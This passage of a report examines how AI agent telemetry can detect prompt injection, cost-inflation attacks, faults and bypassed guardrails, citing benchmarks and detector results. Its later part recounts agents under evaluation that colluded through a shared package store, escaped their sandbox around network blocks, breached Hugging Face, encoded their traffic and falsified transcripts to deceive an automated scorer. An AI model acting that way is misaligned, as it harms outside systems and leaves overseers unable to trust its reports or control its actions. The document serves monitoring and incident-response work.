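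However, style is unlikely to explain most of the result. The detector caught 82% of sessions where the attacker altered only the tools' results, but 37% of sessions where the attacker altered only the arguments. If it mainly recognised glm-4-flash, it should have caught all types of attack about equally well, since the same model was used in all of them.

The results on a second dataset, ATBench, were clearly worse. It has 502 harmless and 497 attacked sessions. Most sessions have only a few tool calls, and the attacks are subtler. The best content detector had an AUROC of 0.784. It caught 61% of the attacks and flagged 21% of the harmless sessions.

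Training data can also make a detector flag harmless activity as an attack. In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to look for attacks in OpenTelemetry traces. Del Rosario estimates that about 90% of the 80,851 training examples concerned attacks. Zavrak's later work cites a false-positive rate of 66.7% for this system, but incorrectly lists it as a tree-based model.

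The model answered 74% of a set of multiple-choice security questions correctly, but failed at judging traces. Del Rosario gave it 15 harmless traces and 15 malicious ones. It cleared none of the harmless traces, calling 10 malicious and five suspicious. It called nine of the malicious traces malicious and six suspicious. The model was therefore slightly more likely to call a trace malicious if the trace was harmless.

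With only 15 harmless traces, the false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 88%. In one false positive, the model described an agent as stealing data when it had queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report. The same steps could be theft or legitimate work, depending on who receives the report and whether somebody asked for it.

Del Rosario then told the model that most business workflows are harmless and gave it two worked examples, one of them a harmless report. The results did not change. Del Rosario proposes retraining the model on equal numbers of harmless and malicious traces, with a target false-positive rate of 30% to 50%. Even if retraining meets that target, the retailer would get at least 30,000 false alerts a day.

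### Tokens and cost

An agent that carries out both the user's task and an attacker's should use more tokens. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came across signs of this while testing a defence against prompt injection. The defence reruns each step with any instructions in the outside material weakened. If a tool call doesn't occur in the rerun, the defence blocks the original call, because the outside material probably caused it.

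AttriGuard runs every step again, which should roughly double the number of tokens. When He and colleagues attacked an agent based on Llama 3.3 70B, the average input rose from 22,770 tokens without AttriGuard to 45,419 with it. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose only from 11,924 to 12,804. They explain that the undefended Gemini agent was already using extra tokens to carry out injected tasks, which AttriGuard prevented.

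This is an inference, because the comparison of token use includes no runs without an attack. Another defence in the comparison, PromptArmor, allows a rough check. It uses a separate model to remove injected instructions before the agent reads them, and fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded against it. The Gemini agent used an average of 6,441 input tokens with PromptArmor and 85% more without a defence. The Llama agent used 20% more without a defence. Attacks succeeded in 33% of the undefended Gemini runs and 19% of the undefended Llama runs, so the increase in tokens was larger for the agent with more successful attacks. PromptArmor may also have removed some harmless text, which would exaggerate the difference.

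The support run used 76% more input tokens than usual, so an increase of this size seems realistic. But these figures are averages over many different tasks, some needing up to 18 tool calls. Without knowing how much harmless runs vary, nobody can calculate how many of them an alarm would flag.

He and colleagues also distinguish attacks that need additional tools from those that only change the arguments of tools the agent would use anyway. The second kind, like the wrong-order variation, may leave the cost almost unchanged.

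Cost is a more direct signal when the attacker's aim is to run up the bill. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied attacks in which a malicious tool returns long but plausible results and encourages the agent to continue. The agent's program resends all earlier results with each model call, so the user pays for them again and again. If the first input has P tokens, each tool result adds T tokens and the agent makes N model calls, the total input is:

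N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

If P and T are both 1,000, five calls use 15,000 input tokens and ten calls use 55,000. Token use grows the same way in harmless runs, so high use does not prove an attack.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the cost of 69 attacked sessions and nine harmless ones from the providers' list prices. The median cost was $0.715 for the attacked sessions and $0.014 for the harmless ones. A limit of $0.10 would have flagged 51 of the attacked sessions (74%) and none of the harmless ones, which cost at most $0.025. It would have flagged only 5 of 14 sessions in which the attack adjusted the length of its results to avoid detection.

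Zhang and colleagues also tested a monitor that tracks how much the input grows from one model call to the next. It raises an alarm if the input grows by more than 10,000 tokens, or by more than both 2,000 tokens and three times the length of the first input. In replays of 41 recorded attacks, it was the first of several checks to raise an alarm in 40 cases. It wrongly flagged 2 of 1,050 harmless runs (0.19%). They did not release their code or data because of the risk of misuse, so other researchers can't repeat the replays.

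This monitor would miss the data theft in the support run. The first input had 1,200 tokens, and the largest increase was 1,800 tokens, when the three account records entered the text. Data theft can add few tokens compared with the ordinary growth of a run, while an attack meant to run up the bill has to add many to do damage.

Cost limits can stop longer harmless tasks. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave an agent 24 legitimate tasks with many steps, and a fixed limit of $0.10 stopped nine of them before they were complete. The tasks cost about $0.10 on average, four times as much as the most expensive harmless session in the earlier comparison. The zero false-positive rate in that comparison therefore depended on the harmless sessions being short.

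Zhang and colleagues then raised the limit in stages, but only after a separate program verified that the agent had reached a milestone in its task. The staged limit stopped none of the 24 tasks early, and the agent completed 22 correctly, compared with 13 under the fixed limit. Cost was more informative when combined with progress, so the retailer's engineers could likewise inspect runs that cost a lot but achieve little.

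### Rates on live traffic

Several of these detectors would identify an attack too late to interrupt it. Zavrak's detector classifies a session only after its last tool call, so it suits investigations and compliance audits. The growth monitor and AttriGuard can act during a run, but AttriGuard almost tripled the average time per task, from about 11 to 32 seconds with Gemini and from 14 to 41 with Llama.

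Zavrak's detectors also need labelled attacks to learn from. When Zavrak used only 10% of the labels in RAS-Eval, the AUROC of one content detector fell from 0.94 to 0.80, and with 1% it fell to 0.58. Even 10% is roughly 300 attacked sessions, and the retailer may not have recognised that many attacks.

The mix of runs is also unrealistic. Attacks make up 86% of the sessions in RAS-Eval, compared with 0.01% of the retailer's runs. At the RAS-Eval mix, about 99% of the alerts from Zavrak's XGBoost detector would be for actual attacks. The table instead applies the measured rates to the retailer's mix. The false-positive rate for TraceAegis is calculated from its reported precision and accuracy, which imply that the test included about 300 normal traces.

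| Detector and test | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Precision at the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost on content, RAS-Eval | 93% | 7.1% | 13 | 0.13% |
| Random forest (a tree ensemble) on content, ATBench | 61% | 21% | 2.9 | 0.03% |
| TraceAegis, best clinic version | 96% | 3.3% | 29 | 0.29% |
| Del Rosario's language model on traces | 60% | 67% | 0.9 | 0.01% |
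| Growth monitor, attacks on the bill | 98% | 0.19% | 512 | 5% |

The rows can't be used to rank the detectors, because each detector was tested on different attacks and different harmless runs. The growth monitor has the highest likelihood ratio partly because the attacks it was tested on were designed to be expensive.

Some of the false-positive rates also come from very few harmless runs. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which tested software that finds unapproved agents on employees' computers, recorded no false alarms in nine harmless episodes. The $0.10 limit also had none in nine harmless sessions. A detector that wrongly flags 28% of harmless runs would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none in nine runs. The growth monitor was tested on 1,050 harmless runs, but its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.7%, which would reduce its precision at the retailer from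 5% to about 1.4%.

*Detecting Shadow AI* also found that no single source of evidence was enough. For example, network records could not reveal agents whose models ran on the employee's own computer. The software covered more kinds of agent by combining several sources. The retailer could similarly use a cost monitor for attacks that run up its bill and a content detector for altered tool results. But the highest likelihood ratio in the table, the growth monitor's, is about a twentieth of what the retailer would need for half of its alerts to be true.

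## Experiments on detecting faults and bypassed guardrails

No one can respond properly to an alarm without knowing what caused it. Most of the retailer's unusual runs probably come from ordinary faults, such as a slow database or a tool that returns the wrong data. A few may come from an attacker or a guardrail that let a forbidden request through. If the engineers can't tell these causes apart, they will either send the security team too many ordinary faults or fail to pass on the alarms it needs.

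### Planting faults in working agents

Researchers usually test detectors with fault injection, in which they cause a fault on purpose at a chosen point in a run, so they know what the detector should find. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to reproduce by waiting for them to occur naturally.

Much of this work measures how well agents cope with faults. The tool AgentChaos tampers with the responses agents receive from their models and offers 65 fault configurations. In tests on five agent systems, the faults lowered task success by up to about 50 percentage points.

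*When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests instead whether a detector can recognise the fault afterwards. Its benchmark, AgentChaosBench, is a separate project from AgentChaos. It uses five applications, each with three to five agents. The applications write database queries, books, social media posts and web pages, and help with recruitment. Each ran on five inputs under eleven conditions, ten with a fault and one without, producing 275 traces.

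Zhang and colleagues caused the faults with small programs placed between the agents and their tools, models and guardrails. They recorded the runs in Langfuse, removed every marker of the injection, and kept the answers separately. Each faulty run has a fault-free counterpart with the same input and model, Qwen3.5-9B, so differences between the two should come from the fault. A larger model than this small one might react differently, for example by detecting that a tool's result makes no sense.

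An automated audit checked that each fault left its intended mark in the trace, except for a delay of about 15 seconds in a message between agents. The affected step took from 3 seconds less to 26 seconds more than in the fault-free run, because its duration includes the other agent's activity. When Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed one message in ChatDev by a second, runs took an average of 59 seconds longer, but the median increase was only about 7 seconds.

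A mark in the trace doesn't prove that the fault affected the agent's work. *SSCBench* (2026), which examines whether fault-injection tests are valid evidence, uses stricter criteria. It injects a fault only into tasks the agent has already solved without one, and its main analysis counts only runs in which the agent later used the affected information.

### Which faults the detectors recognised

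Zhang and colleagues tested five language models as detectors, without training or worked examples. For each trace, the models ranked the ten fault types and "no fault". The four local models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, put the correct fault first in 13.6% to 19.2% of the faulty runs. The much larger DeepSeek-v4-pro did so in 24.8%. Random guessing would be right about 9% of the time.

The table gives the number of runs, out of 25, in which a model's first three answers included the correct fault. The last row counts the fault-free runs that the model classified as fault-free.

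| Condition | What happened in the run | Largest local model | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool failure | A tool returned an error | 25 | 24 |
| Timeout between agents | A handover took too long and failed | 20 | 23 |
| Slow tool | A tool took 15 seconds longer | 9 | 11 |
| Slow message between agents | A reply took 15 seconds longer | 13 | 7 |
| Looped call | The agent repeated the same call at least three times | 6 | 2 |
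| Misrouted tool call | A different tool received the call | 5 | 3 |
| Misrouted delegation | A different agent received the task | 3 | 10 |
| Oversized response | A very long result entered the model's context | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted output | A tool's result had altered content | 5 | 4 |
| Bypassed guardrail | A forbidden request went ahead | 1 | 1 |
| No fault | Nothing | 24 | 22 |

More than half of DeepSeek's successes came from the two faults that leave an explicit error in the trace. For the other eight, it listed the right fault in 19% of runs. Three random guesses would include the right fault 27% of the time, so DeepSeek probably tended to report no fault.

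The detectors also had trouble locating the faulty component. DeepSeek's first choice was correct in 31% of the 225 runs where the fault had a definite location. It got both the type and the location right in 22%, compared with 8% to 16% for the local models. When Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek again on the same traces, its first answer changed in 48% of cases, although its overall accuracy stayed almost the same.

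Full traces had a median length of about 108,000 tokens, so Zhang and colleagues also made a short version with one line per step, giving the step's duration, output size, number of identical calls and a brief preview of the output. DeepSeek scored 21.6% on the full traces, slightly less than on the short ones, and running it on them cost 8.6 times as much.

The scores are low partly because these models miss evidence that is in the traces. Every looped run had at least three identical calls, and the short version showed the count, yet DeepSeek listed the loop in only 2 of 25 runs. A rule in ordinary code would have caught all 25. It would need exceptions, because harmless software also repeats calls. In one run, for example, an agent framework checked its event queue 1,591 times. Zhang and colleagues left such rules for future work.

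AgentTelemetry, an open-source package by Krishna Chaitanya Balusu, takes an approach closer to this. It records nine kinds of span, including guardrail checks and handovers between agents, and its modules look for problems such as endless retries, circular delegation and runaway costs. According to its project page, it detected 8 of 8 fault types "at FDR = 1.0". FDR presumably means fault detection rate here, because a false discovery rate (the usual meaning in statistics) of 1.0 would mean that every alert was false. The page gives no false-positive rate, and its list of faults doesn't include bypassed guardrails or corrupted output.

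*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger AgentTelemetry experiment with 14 fault types, five levels of telemetry and 2,940 configurations. The experiment tested which faults each kind of record can expose. It did not compare detectors, so it can't show whether a better detector would do well on AgentChaosBench.

False alarms are hard to judge from AgentChaosBench as well, because it has only 25 fault-free runs. DeepSeek wrongly reported a fault in three of them, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The smallest model recognised only one of the 25 as harmless. Rates from real deployments may not make up for the small sample. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) warns against comparing the share of production alerts that analysts judged false with a benchmark's false-positive rate per task.

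### Why a bypassed guardrail looks normal

In the guardrail runs, the injector overrode the guardrail's verdict so that a request that should have been blocked went ahead. The trace then shows that the guardrail returned "pass", as it does for every legitimate request, so only someone who knows both the policy and the request can tell that the verdict was wrong. The detectors usually reported no fault, and each listed the bypass among its first three answers in at most 1 of 25 runs.

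Zhang and colleagues also gave detectors the fault-free run of the same input for comparison. This helped with faults that involve a measurable change. For the 14-billion-parameter model, recognition of oversized responses rose by 55 percentage points and of slow tools by 35. Recognition of corrupted output fell by 5 to 15 points, and recognition of bypassed guardrails stayed the same or fell by up to 5. The reported gains are for three local models, so a stronger model might make better use of the comparison.

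Oddly, comparison with the fault-free run didn't help detect bypassed guardrails. If a request broke the policy, a working guardrail should have blocked it in the fault-free run, and the two verdicts would differ. Zhang and colleagues explain that the guardrail also returns "pass" in the fault-free run when the input is harmless. But they define a bypass as letting through a request that the guardrail should block. If some of the inputs were harmless, the override changed nothing in those runs, and no detector could have found it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a "pass" verdict alone gives little information, but weaker evidence about how hard it is to detect that a guardrail let through a plainly forbidden request.

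The support run has the same problem without any override. Its input check allowed a ticket with a hidden instruction, probably because it failed to recognise the instruction. In the trace, this mistake looks the same as a forged verdict or a correct one. If the retailer had kept the ticket's text, it could run the check again on a copy. If the "allow" was forged, the second run would probably return "block". If the check can't recognise the instruction, it would allow the ticket again, and the retailer would need a different check, or a person, to find the mistake.

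Statistics on guardrail decisions can help reviewers find possible faults. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system that records the agent, policy version and final outcome for each decision, and compares the active policy with a shadow policy, which evaluates the same requests without affecting them. If the two policies' decisions on a request differ, someone should read it. But neither the number of differing decisions nor the share of blocked requests is an error rate, because the active policy may be wrong. Measuring errors requires examples with known labels or an independent review. The system's routine metrics leave out prompts and responses, so a reviewer has to get the text from somewhere else.

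Another approach gives the detector the policy. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes AgentRx, which takes a failed run, the descriptions of the agent's tools and the policy for the task. It turns these into conditions, checks each step of the run against them and logs every violation with the evidence. A language model then uses the log to identify the critical step and the likely cause. One such condition could be the retailer's check that each opened account belongs to the customer who asked.

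Microsoft's benchmark for AgentRx consists of 115 failed runs, so somebody already knew that something had gone wrong in each case. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) also reports that checking runs against explicit conditions locates failures much better than earlier methods, again on runs that ended badly. The support run ended well, and a user may be satisfied with a run that bypassed a guardrail. Nobody will submit such runs for diagnosis unless another signal selects them.

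### Noticing a failure without finding its cause

Even a reliable alarm may come without the evidence needed to explain it. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tests a fault similar to the wrong-order variation on the support run. An agent has to update one record, but at some step the researchers insert a valid reference to a different record. The later steps work correctly on the wrong record, until a final check finds that the result doesn't match the task. The benchmark has 216 faulty traces and 96 clean ones, all generated by a program.

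Five language models had to determine whether each trace contained a fault and identify the step where it began. With only metadata, or only the fields that fit the OpenTelemetry conventions, they detected faults with F1 scores of 99.5% to 100% but identified the step where the fault began in at most 0.5% of cases. With the full trace, they identified that step in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the model.

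The fault was easy to notice because the final check had already recorded a failure. The retailer has no such check on order numbers, so its engineers wouldn't even notice a fault.

The content of the agent's decisions, here the reference it had chosen, was the most important information for finding the cause. When Zhu and Pu removed this content, no model found the origin of any fault. They had built pairs of faults that differed only in the step where they began. Without the decision content, the two traces in a pair were identical, so the same answer could not be right for both.

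The correct response to such a trace is that the cause is unknown. Zhu and Pu instructed the models to name an origin only if the evidence supported it. This reduced unsupported answers by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points for three models, but the other two still named an origin every time. An engineer who relied on either of those two might repair the wrong component and assume the fault was fixed.

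### Faults that could pass for attacks

AgentChaosBench contains no attacks, so nobody has measured how often its faults would be mistaken for attacks. The comparison below is an inference from the faults' definitions.

| Injected fault | Mark in the trace | Attack that could leave a similar mark | Evidence that might separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped call | Repeated calls with the same tool and input | An instruction to keep working, meant to run up the bill | The text the agent read before it began to repeat the call |
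| Corrupted output | A tool result that differs from the normal one | An attacker altering the result | The same record in the source system |
| Misrouted delegation | An unexpected agent receiving the task | An instruction that redirects work to an agent with wider permissions | A record of what chose the recipient |
| Oversized response | An unusually long result | A malicious tool that pads its results | The content, and who supplied the tool |

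Loops are the clearest case because researchers have used them as attacks. *LumiMAS* (2025), a study of monitoring for systems with several agents, includes an attack meant to make an agent repeatedly follow deceptive web addresses until it exhausts the system. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that retries may indicate an attack, for example when they occur in rapid succession, follow errors that retrying can't fix, or come from several agents at once. A broken tool could easily cause rapid retries too.

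In a trace without arguments, the three account lookups in the support run appear as identical `get_account` lines, and an engineer might reasonably mistake them for a retry loop. A loop would request the same account three times, but the support agent opened three different accounts. Fingerprints of the arguments would show this difference without exposing the account numbers.

Misrouted delegation is harder to resolve because the necessary record may not exist. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) cites research showing that different assignments of authority among agents can produce identical logs. An analyst could then see that the wrong agent did the work but not who or what had authorised it.

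### When in a run a failure becomes visible

The support agent sent its reply after 9 seconds, so it also matters how early a monitor can detect a problem. CatchBench tests 72 detectors, from simple rules to language models, with the information available before, during and after a run. It uses 1,187 agent configurations and 1,162 recorded runs. The runs come from existing collections of successes and failures, not attacks.

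The task before a run is to find tools that an agent has but doesn't need. The best language model achieved an F1 score of 0.695, a modest improvement over the 0.601 from flagging every tool. This check wouldn't have helped the retailer much if its agent sometimes has a legitimate reason to open an account.

How well failures can be detected during a run depends on the type of work. On SWE-Gym, a collection of software engineering runs, a model that used only the size of the run had an AUROC of 0.794 after a quarter of the steps. Adding information about how the steps depended on each other made almost no difference. Size is informative because failed runs in this collection are shorter. But the full length of a run can be calculated from exactly its first quarter, and a live monitor can't do this because it has no way to tell when a quarter of the run is complete.

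The airline and retail tasks in tau-bench are closer to the retailer's situation, and the detectors did clearly worse on them. No detector reached an AUROC of 0.70 at any point. The best average over the course of the runs was 0.645, and the best score on complete traces was 0.665, so waiting until the end of a run barely helped.

In reviews of 126 failed runs, GPT-5.5 identified the step that caused the failure 45% of the time, compared with 12% for random guessing. In separate tests, the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 identified it 45% to 50% of the time. Models stronger than those in AgentChaosBench therefore still miss this step about half the time, even when told that the run failed.

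Zhao and colleagues also injected their own faults but chose not to treat the results as evidence. In one set, a simple rule found every fault from marks left by the editing, without analyzing the run itself. AgentChaosBench's detectors had no training examples from which to learn such a shortcut, but a detector trained on the benchmark's traces might learn one.

Short runs give a monitor little evidence. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) compares statistical detectors on runs with injected faults. When at most three steps followed the fault, a detector with memory of earlier steps had a detection rate 9 percentage points higher than one without. The difference was 40 points when at least nine steps followed. In the support run, only four steps followed the first unnecessary lookup.

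### The missing mixed benchmark

To measure how often a monitor confuses faults, attacks and policy violations, researchers would need a benchmark with labeled examples of all three. No such benchmark appears to have been published.

LumiMAS comes closest to testing the detection of both faults and bypassed guardrails. The failures it tests include prompt injection and memory poisoning (planting false information in an agent's stored memory), along with hallucination and bias, which are weaknesses of the model itself. One of its attacks makes the model produce output in an invalid format, which most engineers would treat as a bug. But its test sets have only 200 logs each, half of them harmless, and they don't cover broken tools or overridden guardrails.

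Other benchmarks are larger but concentrate on attacks or misconduct. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) has about 6,200 traces and combines prompt injection with decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful request into harmless-looking parts, but it describes no operational faults. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) is about distinguishing honest failure from reward hacking, in which an agent games the measure of its success. According to its title, a more capable monitor distinguishes the two better. This is close to the retailer's problem, except that here the agent itself is suspected of misconduct.

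*AgentDrift* (2026) has 12,536 runs with a label on every step. Besides successful attacks, it includes attacks that the agent resisted and harmless runs whose content looks like an attack, so it can test whether a detector is only reacting to suspicious wording. The harmless runs don't include malfunctioning tools, so a detector could pass that test and still mistake a fault for an attack, such as when the order database returns the wrong customer's record.

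## What incident reports show about which channel noticed first

Real incidents combine faults, attacks and broken rules in a way that no published benchmark yet does, and incident reports sometimes record who noticed what and when.

Two intrusions that did not involve AI were discovered through what would now count as quality data. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who helped run the computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, looked into a 75-cent discrepancy in the accounts for computer time. The cause was an intruder using the laboratory's machines to reach military computers, and Stoll took most of a year to trace him to West Germany. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins to a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He found that someone had hidden a backdoor in xz, a compression library used by most versions of Linux.

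Stoll could read both the accounts and the login records, and Freund could time the logins and examine the library's files, so neither had to persuade another team to investigate a tiny anomaly.

An attack by AI agents in July 2026 is unusually well documented because both companies involved published accounts of it. From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

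### Three warnings before the attack

OpenAI uses ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises, to measure how well its models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. For these tests it switches off some of the safeguards that its customers' agents have. The agents are supposed to work in isolation, but many fetched software from the same internal package store. In May 2026, agents in training began to leave notes for each other there. The first note asked for a missing file, and other agents soon used the store as a message board.

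OpenAI's August technical report describes three occasions before the attack when staff saw signs of this. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board. The team also noticed cases of internet access that OpenAI did not allow, which are a compliance matter by the definitions used here. OpenAI does not identify the team or describe a response, so it is unclear whether the observation reached anyone who could act on it.

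On 27 June, a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which respond. Agents had gained administrator access to the package store the day before. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

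The responders had traced a security alert to the run that caused it, which is the main purpose of joining records, but the agents carried on. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. Perhaps the sweep seemed less alarming once the responders knew it came from a test of hacking skills, in which agents are supposed to behave like attackers. If so, the extra context led them to underestimate the danger.

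The third warning was a quality problem. Late on 4 July, the agents used the package store so heavily that it became unavailable. Responders investigated the outage the next day and found an unauthorised user account and other changes that pointed to an administrator-level compromise. The agents had held this access for nine days. This is the clearest example in OpenAI's report of a quality signal that exposed an attack, but it depended on luck, because agents that sent fewer requests could have kept their access without causing an outage.

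OpenAI rebuilt the store, withdrew the credential that the agents had shared, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents set up a new message board the next day. When the evaluations resumed, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still did not know about the earlier message board or how much the communication between agents mattered, although responders had found that board eight days before the outage investigation. A joined record would probably have helped, because leaders who saw the June findings in the outage file would have known that the agents were cooperating and might have waited longer before restarting the evaluations.

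According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

### What OpenAI's own data contained during the attack

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents used the new message board. Those agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

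That is more than 500 messages an hour, yet the table of key events in OpenAI's report lists no alert between 7 July and 19 July. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then found a way around them. The blocked attempt was evidence that the agent was trying to leave its sandbox, but OpenAI does not mention an alert about it.

An alarm on the number of requests to the package store might have revealed the new board, especially since heavy traffic had brought the store down a few days earlier. But OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and their ordinary downloads may have hidden the messages.

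The test results contained a better clue. In OpenAI's internal evaluations, 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any model, and ExploitGym's creators had said that some might be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board, so agents discussed them at about 47 times the rate of the others. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

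An engineer who knew this could have asked the security team to inspect runs on unsolved exercises. Suppose that OpenAI started 20,000 agents, spread them evenly over the exercises, and that 93% of the 1,200 agents on the board had unsolved ones. The security team would have had about 4,400 runs to inspect, and a quarter of them would have been using the board. With 50,000 agents, the share would have been a tenth. The retailer's quality alarm is right only about once in 400 times. Both shares are far higher than that, mainly because misconduct was so common among OpenAI's agents. However, OpenAI published the pattern after the attack, and a rule that fits this incident well may not predict others.

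### What Hugging Face noticed

At Hugging Face, the first alarm came from the security channel. The company uses a language model to sort its security telemetry, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that correlating several signals exposed the intrusion.

The company published a more detailed and less flattering timeline on 27 July. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several security tools, including the SIEM, produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or correlated them in time. The two accounts are compatible if the correlation came late.

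Agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, according to OpenAI's timeline. Their last recorded action came about 58 hours later, on Monday afternoon, after Hugging Face had cut network access. Saturday accounted for 44% of the actions that Hugging Face recovered. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

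*Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, by the security vendor Kaspersky, adds that Hugging Face's defences blocked many attempts over several days without anyone reacting. SIEM systems often log blocked attempts as routine information. One blocked attempt may not matter, but a sudden increase can mean that an attacker is persisting.

These signals all belonged to the security channel. Hugging Face's experience is therefore good evidence for correlating alerts from different security tools, but it provides little evidence about the value of quality or compliance data.

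Explaining the attack was harder than noticing it. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox it had used, according to the company's account quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents had also encoded their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only 25% of the secrets in that traffic, and investigators had to reproduce the encoding to find the rest.

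To investigate, Hugging Face first tried to use commercial language models to analyse the logs, but the providers' safety checks blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to a model it could run on its own computers. It says this let it do in hours what would usually take days.

Even then, Hugging Face could tell what the agents had done more easily than why. It believed they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Many of the agents were already confident that their exercise was impossible. Hugging Face had security logs showing the effects of the attack, but the evidence of its cause was in transcripts of a performance test at another company.

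### How the two companies connected their records

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual use of access rights connected with the package store. Agents were now breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, partly with material earlier agents had left behind. According to OpenAI, this activity was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier.

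Responders began to stop the evaluations at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. Agents had solved the assigned exercise three minutes earlier. A quality monitor that checked only for completion would have recorded a success, much as the retailer's monitor did for the support run.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. It asked Hugging Face to replace them and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's package store. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a similar account of the credentials, but that account comes from a conference talk by OpenAI, so it is not independent confirmation.

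The credentials served as a shared key, as a trace identifier would between the retailer's trace and its database log. OpenAI found the match about a day after its own alert, but nine days after the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face. The package store's name might have led to OpenAI sooner. If Hugging Face had already found that name when OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, the two companies could have made the link up to three days earlier by sharing their findings. They published separate disclosures on 16 and 21 July, which SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says described the same intrusion "from opposite ends".

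| First alarm | Channel | Record that explained it | Time to connect them | Likely effect of joined records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port sweep at OpenAI, 27 June | Security | Records of the evaluation | Not stated, but responders managed it in their first investigation | None, since they made the connection and let the evaluation continue |
| Outage at OpenAI, 4 July | Quality | User accounts and settings of the package store | About a day | A warning to leaders about the message board |
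| Intrusion at Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Security | Evaluation transcripts at OpenAI | Nine days from the first data extraction | Up to three days saved, if Hugging Face had the store's name by 17 July |
| Misused access rights at OpenAI, 19 July | Security | For the link to Hugging Face, credentials known to both companies | About a day | A few hours saved at most |

Security tools raised three of these four alarms. The other came from the quality channel, when an outage exposed a compromise that responders had nearly found a week earlier.

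### OpenAI's claims about its newer monitoring

After agents breached Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded a system of automated monitors that examine agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI claims that the current version would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about cheating and deceiving the scorer. But OpenAI knew what to look for when it expanded the system, and it gives no false-positive rate. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their work did not cover OpenAI's investigation or planned remedies, so their findings do not confirm the claim.

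Paging the security team might not have been enough either, because staff received an alert on 27 June and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This should prevent a repeat of the June decision, but it makes false alerts more disruptive. If OpenAI monitored a million harmless runs and wrongly paged staff about 1 in every 10,000, responders would have about 100 needless investigations, each with a 30-minute deadline.

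OpenAI also says that the filters it uses for customers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because every exercise requires the agent to write an exploit. A filter for dangerous hacking would probably flag the honest runs as well, in which case its flags would not show the security team which agents were attacking somebody else's servers.

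A more promising approach is to have a separate model review tool calls that need extra permissions before they run. In preliminary tests, this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the attack runs that OpenAI examined. OpenAI does not give a result for honest runs.

The reliability of the transcripts matters too. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, which made it appear that the agent had run a different command. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different copies of the record.

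The agents falsified transcripts to fool an automated quality scorer, but the same transcripts would also mislead a security investigator who relied on them. A network log that the agents cannot edit could expose a false entry if the investigator can match the log to the transcript.

### Sixty-three runaway bills

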